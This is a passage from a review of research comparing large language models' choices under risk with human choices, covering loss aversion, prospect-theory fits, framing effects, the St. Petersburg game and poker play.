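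Context can also change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed close to risk neutrality in most of 13 realistic scenarios on subjects such as medicine, farming and transport. The clear exception was an investment decision for a teachers' pension fund, in which both were strongly risk-averse. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the scenarios. In one answer about the pension fund, it calculated that the risky option would return 7% on average, but still chose a certain 6% because the pension fund had fixed obligations to its retirees. A β estimated from portfolio questions may therefore make a newer model seem more cautious than it is elsewhere, while a certainty equivalent from a game with tokens may understate its caution with someone's savings.

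## How models' risky choices compare with people's

A model may be nearly risk-neutral about game tokens but cautious about a pension fund. To find out whether people would choose the same way, researchers would have to ask them the same questions, which they seldom do. Most studies instead compare the model with published values, such as Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25.

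Early studies gave models tasks designed for human participants. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023), in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on a series of tasks from psychology experiments. Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo (2024), in *LLM Economicus?*, used utility theory to describe the biases of several models and found the models neither fully human-like nor fully rational. Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans*, reported that GPT-4 showed human-like traits in economic games. Developers have since trained models to work through a problem before they answer, and these models' risky choices differ from those of both conversational models and people.

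### People and models facing the same gambles

Ge and colleagues gave the same pairs of gambles to 20 models and to 360 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants. Seven of the models are hosted systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and seven are open-weight models. The other six are training snapshots of three of those open-weight models, so the 20 models are not all independent of one another.

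The experiment uses only three pairs of gambles. Each pair has a version with gains, which the table shows, and a version with losses of the same size.

| Gamble A | Gamble B | Average payoffs | Payoff maximiser | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | A |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | A |

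The payoff maximiser, a second benchmark alongside people, is an imaginary risk-neutral chooser that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The last column gives the choices predicted by Tversky and Kahneman's prospect-theory formulas with their median parameters. When the payoffs are losses, every choice in the last two columns flips. For example, the maximiser accepts a certain loss of $3,500, while the prospect-theory chooser takes an 80% chance of losing $5,000. These two choosers make opposite choices in the second and third pairs and the same choices in the first.

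Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1. For each question, Ge and colleagues recorded how often the model and the people chose a given gamble, then correlated the model's rates with the people's across all the questions.

The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Among the hosted systems, the reasoning models' choices (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximiser's. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlation was below 0.5. Two models from the same group correlated at more than 0.8, but a reasoning model and a conversational one typically correlated at about 0.6 or less. The split remained when the wording of the prompt changed slightly.

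Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models chose much like the people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The people's choices correlated with the payoff maximiser's at only 0.14. The conversational models therefore chose differently from both the people and the reasoning models, though they were a little closer to the people than the reasoning models were.

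Some of this distance comes from disagreement among the participants. For the gambles with stated odds, a prospect-theory formula predicted the share of participants choosing each gamble with a correlation of 0.79 and a mean squared error of 0.004. These figures imply that the share varied across questions with a standard deviation of only about 10 percentage points. If a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a question, its shares swing between almost 0% and almost 100% across questions. Its correlation with people shows only whether those swings go in the same direction as the much smaller changes in the participants' shares.

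The participants did not behave like the prospect-theory chooser in the table either. On the gambles with stated odds, that chooser's answers would correlate with the payoff maximiser's at −0.33. Textbook values would have been a poor substitute for the 360 people's answers, even though Ge and colleagues chose gambles similar to the classic ones.

### Losses, option order and explanations

Reasoning models usually reversed their choice when gains became losses, as a payoff maximiser does, while conversational models often did not. People were closer to the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues' score compares the share choosing A for gains with the share choosing B for losses, and it is perfect when the two are equal. A payoff maximiser gets a perfect score, but so do someone who tosses a coin and the prospect-theory chooser in the table. Someone who is always risk-averse and takes the certain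 $3,500 both as a gain and as a loss gets the worst possible score on that pair. The score therefore cannot show that people ignored the difference between gains and losses.

The results for option order are easier to interpret. People were again much closer to the reasoning models, which hardly reacted when the order changed, so a conversational model's position bias makes it less like people.

Ge and colleagues also asked models to give their choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical justification. Most models moved towards the payoff maximiser when they had to give a sentence of explanation, but many moved back when they had to give a mathematical justification. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from the maximiser. Four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed.

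Asking for a mathematical explanation made choices less rational, which seems odd. Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models respond by writing more without reasoning any better. The explanation may also come too late to help, because the prompt asks for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and a model that follows this order chooses a letter before it calculates anything. The experiment didn't compare explaining before a choice with explaining after it, and it didn't test all three instructions on people.

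### Stated odds and past outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience than when they read its odds. To test whether models do something similar, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. A model has much the same task when it reads a fund's past monthly returns instead of a stated probability of loss.

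With past payoffs, every hosted model's choices became less like the payoff maximiser's and more like people's. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for the conversational models, which also became much more like one another. People's choices became more like the payoff maximiser's. At least for the reasoning models, whose own choices changed so little, this shift in people's choices probably explains most of the increased resemblance.

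The open-weight reasoning models were less stable than the hosted ones. Most of them chose very differently when they were shown past payoffs instead of stated odds, although they were still closer to the maximiser than the open-weight conversational models. So a model that chooses rationally when given the odds may not do so when it has to estimate them from data.

A list of payoffs also contains less information than the true odds. In the first pair, the average payoffs differ by only 36 cents, so the worse gamble will look better in almost half of samples with 20 outcomes from each. Many models chose more rationally with 100 outcomes than with 20, as expected if small samples were part of the problem. This improvement also makes it unlikely that the models were losing track of long lists. A model that chooses differently after seeing a list of payoffs therefore does not necessarily have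 a different risk preference.

### How far the fitted parameters can be trusted

Ge and colleagues summarised risk preferences by fitting a version of prospect theory that keeps Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting and their exponent on money, here called σ. Two further parameters, one for gains and one for losses, measure how consistently a chooser takes the better option. For the gambles with stated odds, σ was 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the seven hosted models. At face value, people and models value money in almost the same way and differ mainly in consistency. The reasoning models' consistency parameters were between 711 and 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed. For people, the parameter was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which amounts to choosing between losses at random.

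The similarity in σ is weak evidence, though, because three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% interval for people runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which includes both strong risk aversion and strong risk seeking. A more conventional version of the formula fits the same human choices about as well with a σ of 0.04. GPT-5.1's estimate of 0.87 lies outside its own interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which suggests that quite different curves reproduce its choices equally well. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise estimates. The experiment also cannot measure loss aversion properly, because no gamble combines a possible gain with a possible loss.

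The correlations are more reliable than the parameters because they do not assume a formula for why people or models choose as they do. They show that reasoning models usually choose the option with the higher average payoff, while people often do not.

### What separates reasoning models from conversational ones

The hosted models differ in too many ways to show what produces the two groups, so Ge and colleagues compared open-weight models that come in both conversational and reasoning versions. The conversational version of Qwen 2.5 7B belongs with the conversational models, and the version that Alibaba trained for mathematics belongs with the reasoning models. The same split appears in Qwen 3 30B and in Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Larger models also tended to be closer than smaller ones to both people and the payoff maximiser, but size doesn't explain the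 split, because the two versions of each model are the same size.

Olmo's developers also released snapshots from its training, which show that the difference between its reasoning and conversational versions was already visible after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages had no systematic effect. Training can also move a model out of the reasoning group, as it did with the conversational version of Olmo 3 7B, which began as an early snapshot of the reasoning version.

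The comparison covers only three pairs of models. It also mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning at the time of the choice, because reasoning models usually write out their reasoning before they choose. *Sparks of Rationality* switched reasoning on and off within the same models, and its results suggest that reasoning at the time of the choice matters too.

### Loss aversion in choices

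*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) included gambles that combine a possible gain with a possible loss, which Ge and colleagues left out. It had no human participants and compared the models' λ with two published values for people, 2.25 and 1.96.

In June 2026, researchers gave nine post-trained models choices between a sure amount and an even-chance gamble, with between £0.20 and £12 at stake. A third of the gambles involved only gains, a third involved only losses, and the rest combined a possible gain with a possible loss. Each model faced 30 different sets of 90 choices.

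GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 followed expected value closely. They took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed the same pattern less strictly. The other two models were poor at the task. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that paid less on average than the sure amount, and Llama 4 Maverick turned down most gambles, whether they were good or bad.

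One of two versions of prospect theory fitted the choices of eight of the nine models better than the alternatives did. This doesn't make the models human-like, because their loss-aversion coefficient, λ, ranged only from 0.88 to 1.59. If value is otherwise proportional to money, a person with a λ of 2.25 would accept a coin toss that could lose them £10 only if they could win at least £22.50. For the most loss-averse model, the minimum would be about £16, and for the least loss-averse, it would be less than £9.

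Much of prospect theory's advantage seems to come from ties, where the gamble and the sure amount had the same average. Most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of these cases, while a risk-neutral formula predicts 50%. Prospect theory has enough parameters to capture this preference for certainty and some other small departures from expected value. For GPT-5 nano, the risk-neutral formula correctly predicted 82% of choices and the full version of prospect theory 95%, although the model's λ was barely above 1. Reporting only which theory fitted best would therefore make this model seem far more like a person than it is.

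A smaller study shows that λ can mislead when read on its own. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, presented 56 gambles to Qwen 2.5 32B, 100 times each, and compared the fitted parameters with Tversky and Kahneman's. The model was close to risk-neutral for gains and had a λ of 1.54, which the paper describes as mild loss aversion. But the fitted exponents also differed, at 1.062 for gains and 0.932 for losses. With these exponents, a gain of 100 has a value of about 133 and a loss of 100 a value of about −113, so the gain counts for more than the loss at that size even though λ is well above 1.

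When the prompt told the model to answer as Joseph or as Kelly, λ fell from 1.54 to 0.80. Corazzini and colleagues were looking for a gender difference, but both names gave the same result. Giving the model an identity, male or female, changed λ by much more than any gender difference they were looking for.

### Why ratings of single outcomes point the other way

Marks and Vollberg also asked the same models to rate how it would feel to win or lose various amounts, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They treat the ratings as descriptions that the models produce when asked, not as evidence that the models feel anything.

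When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses at every amount tested. The difference was clearest in Gemini 3 Flash, which rated gains of £6 to £12 close to the maximum of +50 but losses of the same size only about −26. For amounts of £2 or less, it rated gains about +38 and losses about −10. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. People who rated outcomes in a similar experiment gave gains and losses about equal weight, so the models differ from people in these ratings as well as in their choices.

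The ratings also rose very little with the amount of money. Fitted exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88 for human choices. With an exponent of 0.2, the rating for a £10 gain is only about 1.6 times as strong as the rating for a £1 gain.

If the models chose according to these ratings, they would readily accept gambles that combine a gain with an equal loss, but most do not. This apparent contradiction may arise because a choice puts two options side by side, whereas a single rating offers nothing to compare with. When Marks and Vollberg had GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rate the whole list of outcomes at once, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money. GPT-5 nano no longer gave extra weight to gains, and Kimi gave slightly more weight to losses than to gains.

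Comparing outcomes thus seems to remove most of the asymmetry, which would explain why the asymmetry is missing from the models' choices. However, the list format alone could also encourage a model to spread its ratings evenly. In another version, the models rated outcomes one by one with their earlier ratings in view. Their ratings again became more proportional to the money, though less so than with the full list, which suggests that format is not the whole explanation. These versions used only two models, but both gave similar results when the outcomes were rises and falls in a share price.

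Putting a gain and a loss side by side tends to bring out loss aversion in people, but it led these models to weight the two about equally. A financial tool built on a model will probably give too much weight to gains if it asks the model to score each possible outcome separately and then adds up the scores. If it instead asks the model to choose between complete options, it will probably treat gains and losses nearly alike, so neither method reproduces the loss aversion that a typical client shows.

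### Human-like biases in models from 2022 to 2024

An older set of models appears to show the opposite trend, with better models choosing more like people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. They took a large advanced model, a smaller version and an older one from each of four developers. Each model answered six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, and repeated each question 100 times. An answer counted as human-like if it was irrational in the same way as the most common answer in published experiments, and as rational if it agreed with expected utility theory and correct use of probability.

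One preference question, which Kahneman and Tversky devised, has two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second, so the description alone changes their choice. The question tests this effect more directly than the gambles in Ge and colleagues' experiment, where gains and losses lead to different final amounts.

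The table gives the percentage of the four large models' answers that were human-like. The two-part question concerns a bias called diminishing sensitivity. Narrow framing means judging one decision apart from everything else a person owns, and ambiguity aversion means avoiding gambles with unknown odds. Hyperbolic discounting concerns impatience rather than risk.

| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
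|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Probability weighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow framing | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

These four models resembled people in some of their risk preferences but not others. All of them avoided unknown odds, as people do, but none distorted stated probabilities the way people do. They differed from one another on loss aversion, with GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B giving the rational answer every time.

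Across the six preference questions, the large advanced models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than the older models, and rational answers 23 points less often. Compared with the smaller models, they gave rational answers 33 points less often, and their 22-point lead in human-like answers was not statistically significant. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. The regression estimates describe the preference biases as a group, so they don't show that any single bias, such as loss aversion, increased. On the belief questions, however, the large advanced models gave rational answers 41 points more often than the older models and 24 points more often than the smaller ones.

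Bini and colleagues got a similar result for preferences with a task closer to investing, in which they showed six of the models 1,000 share-price charts and asked how much of a fixed sum they would invest. The larger models' investments depended more on visually striking price movements, which also predict how much people invest, though the effect was not significant in every test.

The trend in preferences warrants caution. It rests on only six questions, and most models gave the same answer nearly every time, so 100 repetitions add little information. The comparison by size treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o's parameter count is not public and it scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test. The questions are among the best known in psychology, so a more capable model may simply be better at reproducing the published answers. Ge and colleagues changed the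 numbers in their gambles to reduce this risk.

Another limitation of the two-part question is that it shows only how a model breaks a tie, because $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 have the same average. GPT-5.2 and similar models can follow expected value almost perfectly and still prefer certainty when the averages are equal, so a model that gives a human-like answer to this question may still come close to maximising its expected payoff in all other choices.

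The trend also predates reasoning models. All 12 of Bini and colleagues' models are conversational, and the newest date from 2024. Among later models, those with reasoning training are usually closer to risk neutrality and less like people. This fits the nearly risk-neutral results that Mikaelson and colleagues obtained for GPT-5.6 with game tokens. The way a model was trained seems to matter more than its general ability, so we can't assume that risk preferences become more human as models improve, or that improvement always leads to risk neutrality.

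### The four comparisons side by side

Only the first study in the table below has a matched human sample, and none of the four covers the strongest models of late 2026.

| Study | Models | Human comparison | Risk aversion | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 20, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 360 people, same gambles | Reasoning models near risk-neutral; conversational models unlike both people and the maximiser | Not measurable with these gambles |
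| Marks and Vollberg | 9 post-trained, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 | Published values | Five models follow expected value closely; most prefer certainty in a tie | λ from 0.88 to 1.59, against 1.96 to 2.25 in people |
| Bini and colleagues | 12, from 2022 to 2024 | Majority answers in published experiments | Three of four large models cautious with gains and risk-seeking with losses | Human-like answers in two of four large models |
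| Corazzini and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B | Published values | Near risk-neutral for gains | λ of 1.54, or 0.80 with a named persona |

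## Whether human-like choices come from human-like reasoning

A language model that chooses a certain $500 over an even chance of $1,000 makes the same choice as most people, but possibly for a different reason. It may have weighed the risk, or it may have repeated the result of a published experiment. Post-training may also have taught it to sound careful, in which case it would favour the safe option almost regardless of the amounts and odds.

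Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from one answer, but they can by altering the task and comparing the answers. If a model weighs risk, its answer should change when the payoffs, the odds or the chooser's wealth change, but not when the prompt mentions a famous experiment. If it relies on recall, it should give the human answer to the well-known version but not to one with a different story and different numbers. If it has only learned to sound careful, it should stay cautious in every version, even when the gamble becomes far more attractive.

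### Recall of published experiments

The most direct test for recall is to tell the model which experiment it is in. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on Tversky and Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem and an invented equivalent about a logistics failure. Each problem was given with and without a statement that the model was taking part in a framing study. In the disease problem, an outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Many people prefer the sure option in this version but gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths, so that the sure option is 400 people dying. The table shows how far the share of sure choices fell, in percentage points, when the prompt described losses instead of gains.

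| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook outbreak | 2 | 62 |
| Invented equivalent | 2 | 79 |

The corresponding human figure is about 50 points. Without the name, the model took the sure option nearly every time under both descriptions, which fits trained caution or a preference for certainty in a tie. With the name, it produced the human pattern. The effect was larger for the invented story than for the textbook outbreak, the opposite of what we would expect if the model had been repeating the published result from memory. Bose suggests that the model may have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show and acted accordingly. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one model and one pair of stories.

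A test of conformity gave clearer evidence that a model was recalling a specific experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B repeated a group's wrong answer about the lengths of lines 46% of the time. When invented symbols replaced the lines, it repeated the group's wrong answer 4% of the time.

Other models respond to gain-loss framing even when the prompt doesn't name an experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four similar scenarios, each in a gain version and a loss version. All six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the sure option less often in the loss versions, by 27 to 79 points. The models answered without reasoning first. Paraphrasing the scenarios changed the difference by up to 50 points in the most sensitive model.

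The difference shrank in most cases when the models could read extra information about the options. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining difference came from the outbreak described in deaths, where they chose the sure option 73% and 66% of the time, respectively, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The models may have recalled the famous problem or reacted to the mention of deaths, but Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test which. The extra information also mostly counted against the gamble, so the high figures elsewhere don't show that these models had stopped responding to the wording.

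### A gamble with an infinite average

The St. Petersburg game, a puzzle from the eighteenth century, allows a sharper test because the calculated answer and the human answer are so far apart. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The chance that heads first appears on toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is then 2^n dollars, so every possible length of game adds exactly $1 to the average:

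(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A risk-neutral player should therefore pay any price to play. People usually offer only a few dollars, so a low bid is human-like. Expected utility theory can explain such bids, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Someone with a CRRA coefficient of 0.5 values the game at about $5.83. Prospect theory, the best-known description of human choice, cannot explain them with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters. Each extra toss multiplies the prize's value by about 1.84 but divides its decision weight by only about 1.53, so the game's total value grows without limit.

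In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most ran with built-in reasoning switched off. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite bid, with a median of $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 did, with a median of $20. These bids look human, but the prompt asked for "a specific number in dollars (e.g., 10, 20, 100, etc.)", so the models may simply have repeated one of the examples.

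When the prompt told the models to calculate the expected value first, 23 of the 28 still gave a finite bid, so a failure to do the mathematics does not explain their low bids.

### What happens when the game changes

Huang and colleagues then altered the game in four ways. In the first version, the game stops after 20 tosses and pays 2^20 dollars if heads has not appeared. In the second, the player has $10,000 and can play 100 times at the same price, so they can pay at most $100 each time. In the third, the player has either $100 or $10,000 in total. In the fourth, the player is a sorter of farm products, a registered nurse or a computer systems manager in Washington, jobs with average pay of about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000 respectively. The last column of the table shows how many models gave the calculated answer or an infinite bid.

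| Altered version | Response that counted as human-like | Calculated answer | Models, at temperatures 0 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tosses at most | Bid falls | $21 | 25 and 26 of 28 |
| 100 plays | Bid per play rises but stays below $100 | $100 | 15 and 13 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | Bid rises with wealth, within limits | The whole sum | 13 and 13 |
| Three occupations | Bid rises with typical pay | None; only an infinite or other extreme bid counted | 0 and 0 |

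The most revealing change limits the game to 20 tosses. The average payout is then $21, with $1 coming from each toss and $1 from the prize for 20 tails, and most models bid exactly that. The full game is better, because it pays the same if heads comes up within 20 tosses and more if it doesn't. Yet the median bid for the full game was $10 at the higher temperature, so many models must have bid at least twice as much for the worse game, which no risk preference can justify.

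A simpler account explains these bids better than weighing risk or sounding careful does. When the arithmetic gives a usable number, the model reports it, and when it gives infinity, the model falls back on a conventional answer, which it remembers from the paradox or takes from the examples in the prompt. A model that weighed risk as cautiously as its first bid implied would have offered well under $21, and so would one that had only learned to sound careful. The repeated game also supports this account, because about half the models bid the $100 limit on each play, which by a rough calculation leaves a player less than a 3% chance of winning back the $10,000.

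The selection of models probably strengthened this pattern. Huang and colleagues dropped 18 other models, including Llama 3 70B, because those models could not calculate the game's expected value.

The changes in wealth and occupation are weaker tests. Five models gave the human-like response when the budget changed, and four to six did when the occupation changed. Most bids in the occupation test were flat or rose and fell in no sensible order. However, the definition of "human-like" comes from earlier research on risk and income, and nobody put these exact questions to people. Under Daniel Bernoulli's solution to the puzzle, in which utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person with $100 would pay about $8 and a person with $10,000 about $14. If wealth equalled a year's pay, the farm worker would offer about $16 and the manager about $19. Someone who rounds to the nearest $10 would bid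 the same for both jobs, which Huang and colleagues would not count as human-like. The 20-toss rule has the same fault. The limit lowers the game's value by less than one cent for the person with a coefficient of 0.5, so a sensible person would probably not change their bid. This criticism does not justify the responses of the models that raised their bids to $21.

### Asking for a human answer, and training for one

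If a model has learned how people respond but doesn't apply that knowledge by default, an instruction might be enough to make it do so. Huang and colleagues added "Imagine you are a human" to the question. Across the four altered versions and 28 models, the number of human-like results out of 112 rose from 13 to 27 at a temperature of zero, but only from 17 to 22 at 0.7. Most results stayed in the same non-human category, and most bids did not change. The instruction had some effect, but it didn't reliably make models respond to changes as a person would.

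Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones (models post-trained to follow requests) gives some evidence on whether training produces careful-sounding answers. At a temperature of zero, the tuned model bid less than its base model in 25 of 48 comparisons. With tuning, calculated answers fell from 17 to 8 out of 42, while human-like ones rose only from 2 to 5. At a temperature of 0.7, human-like results fell from 3 to 1. One would expect lower bids without a more human response to changes if tuning mainly affected how cautious the answers sound.

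But this part of the study covers only three pairs of Qwen models, and the name of one supposed base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, belongs to a version that Alibaba had already post-trained. The results therefore cannot establish how post-training affects risk preferences in general.

### Does prospect theory describe the models?

Another way to look for human-like reasoning is to fit a theory of human choice and check whether it predicts the model's choices. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 35 pairs of gambles that economists had designed for an experiment in Vietnam. They gave each pair to seven models 256 times and told them to choose without reasoning, except that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason but were told not to calculate expected values.

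Wang and colleagues called a fit reliable if the predicted choice rates were off by no more than 0.20 on average and the pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. The pseudo-R² measures how much better the theory predicts the choices than a coin toss would, where 0 means no better. In the table, σ is the exponent on money (the α of Tversky and Kahneman), λ is loss aversion and γ describes the distortion of probabilities.

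| Chooser | σ | λ | γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Reliable fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Vietnam | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
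| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Yes |

The theory fails for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Qwen 2.5 14B has the λ closest to the human value, so a study that reported only λ might have called it the most human-like of the seven. Even among the five reliable fits, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 Mini have a λ at the end of the range of estimates. A λ of 0.010 would mean that the model gives losses almost no weight, which more likely shows that the formula fits poorly than that the model has this preference.

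That leaves three models with believable values, all with λ well below the human 2.63. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models follow prospect theory more closely, but the evidence is mixed, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen failed and the 7-billion-parameter one passed. They also describe the models as slightly less risk-averse than people, but the models' lower exponents suggest more risk aversion, because a lower exponent makes each extra dollar of gain count for less.

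Some of the misfit may come from the method. The formula has no separate parameter for how consistently a model picks the option it values more, so σ has to account for both how the model values money and how noisy its choices are. A model could fail the test because its choices are noisier or more consistent than the formula allows. But *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models (2025)* reached a similar conclusion by another method, finding that neither expected utility nor prospect theory captured the choices of Gemma 2 9B.

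*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior (2025)* compared people and five models on the same gambling task. In the fitted estimates, GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse than the people, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model were less risk-averse than the people and sought risk. All five models distorted probabilities more than the people did.

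### Replacing numbers with words

An adviser is often given odds in phrases such as "a loss is unlikely", so a usable risk preference should stay the same when words replace numbers. Wang and colleagues first estimated the probability each model attached to each phrase. They had the model choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and, for example, being "likely" to win $100, and looked for the stated chance at which it chose each option half the time. People in earlier research put "likely" at about 80%. The estimate was 65% for Qwen 2.5 32B, 50% for GPT-5 Mini and 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures may reflect a dislike of unknown odds as well as the word's meaning, because that dislike would also make a stated 50% more attractive than "likely".

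For the five open-weight models, they then replaced the numbers in the gambles with phrases and fitted the theory again. The exponent on money stayed fairly steady in most of the models, but loss aversion (λ) did not. For Qwen 2.5 32B, λ was 1.21 with numbers and ranged from 0.95 to 2.01 with phrases, depending on which options contained the phrases. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.57 with numbers and ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 with phrases.

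Two details make it hard to attribute the shift to the wording alone. In one version, the phrases appeared only in gambles without losses, yet Mistral's λ still fell from 0.57 to 0.01. The gambles that measure loss aversion had not changed, so the fitting method or the earlier choices shown in the prompt must have caused part of the shift. Some phrases also poorly matched the probabilities they replaced. For Qwen 2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced a 10% chance, although the model had treated the phrase as meaning about 46%. Even after Wang and colleagues rescaled each pair of phrases to add up to 100%, its value was 32%. The experiment shows that rewording can change the fitted parameters substantially, but it is weaker evidence that the models treat equivalent odds differently.

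### Lasting preferences and adjustment to context

People seem to have a fairly stable willingness to take risks, which they adjust to the situation. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, looked for the same combination by having six models play poker at six-player tables, where each player had 1,000 chips. The researchers recorded how often, before the shared cards appeared, a model chose to put chips in and how often it raised the bet.

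The models differed consistently across 30 sessions of 100 hands. When each model played against copies of itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18% to 23% of hands, and GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. Against a mixture of other models, four of the six played much the same way, while GPT-5.4 played more boldly and Gemini more cautiously.

Most models also adjusted when the risks rose. Rong and colleagues increased the larger of the two forced bets in each hand from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. The share of hands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by an average of about 4.75 percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. When one model started with only 500 or 100 chips, most again became more careful. Gemini may have stayed steady because its play already suited all these conditions, or because it failed to respond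 to information that should have mattered.

This resembles the human combination on the surface, but poker alone is a poor measure of risk preference. A model that enters 45% of hands may be risk-seeking, or it may overestimate its cards. The prompt also instructed every model to consider its own and its opponents' remaining chips, so the adjustment partly reflects that instruction. A style that persists through thousands of hands under one prompt may not carry over to decisions about pensions or medicine, whereas the general factor that Frey and colleagues found in people appeared across many different measures. Rong and colleagues say that the pattern doesn't imply human cognitive mechanisms.

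### Where matching outcomes is enough

A defender of the models could reply that people are inconsistent too, so it makes little sense to demand perfect consistency from models meant to imitate them. People's choices vary even when they face the same gambles twice, and also depend on the scenario in which the gambles are presented. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk (2025)* cites a study in seven European countries in which people avoided risk more in health scenarios than in equivalent ones about a bomb.

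This is a good reason to reject consistency as the test of human likeness. It doesn't excuse every inconsistency, because the test should be whether people and models change their answers in the same situations. Random variation also tends to cancel out across many people, but a model that offers more for the worse version of a game will repeat that mistake for everyone who uses it.

For some purposes, it is enough for a model to match human choices. A researcher who wants a first guess at the average answer to a familiar survey question can check the model against existing human data and doesn't need to know how the model reaches its answers. The same is true of a tool that chooses from a short, fixed menu, provided its operator has tested every option.

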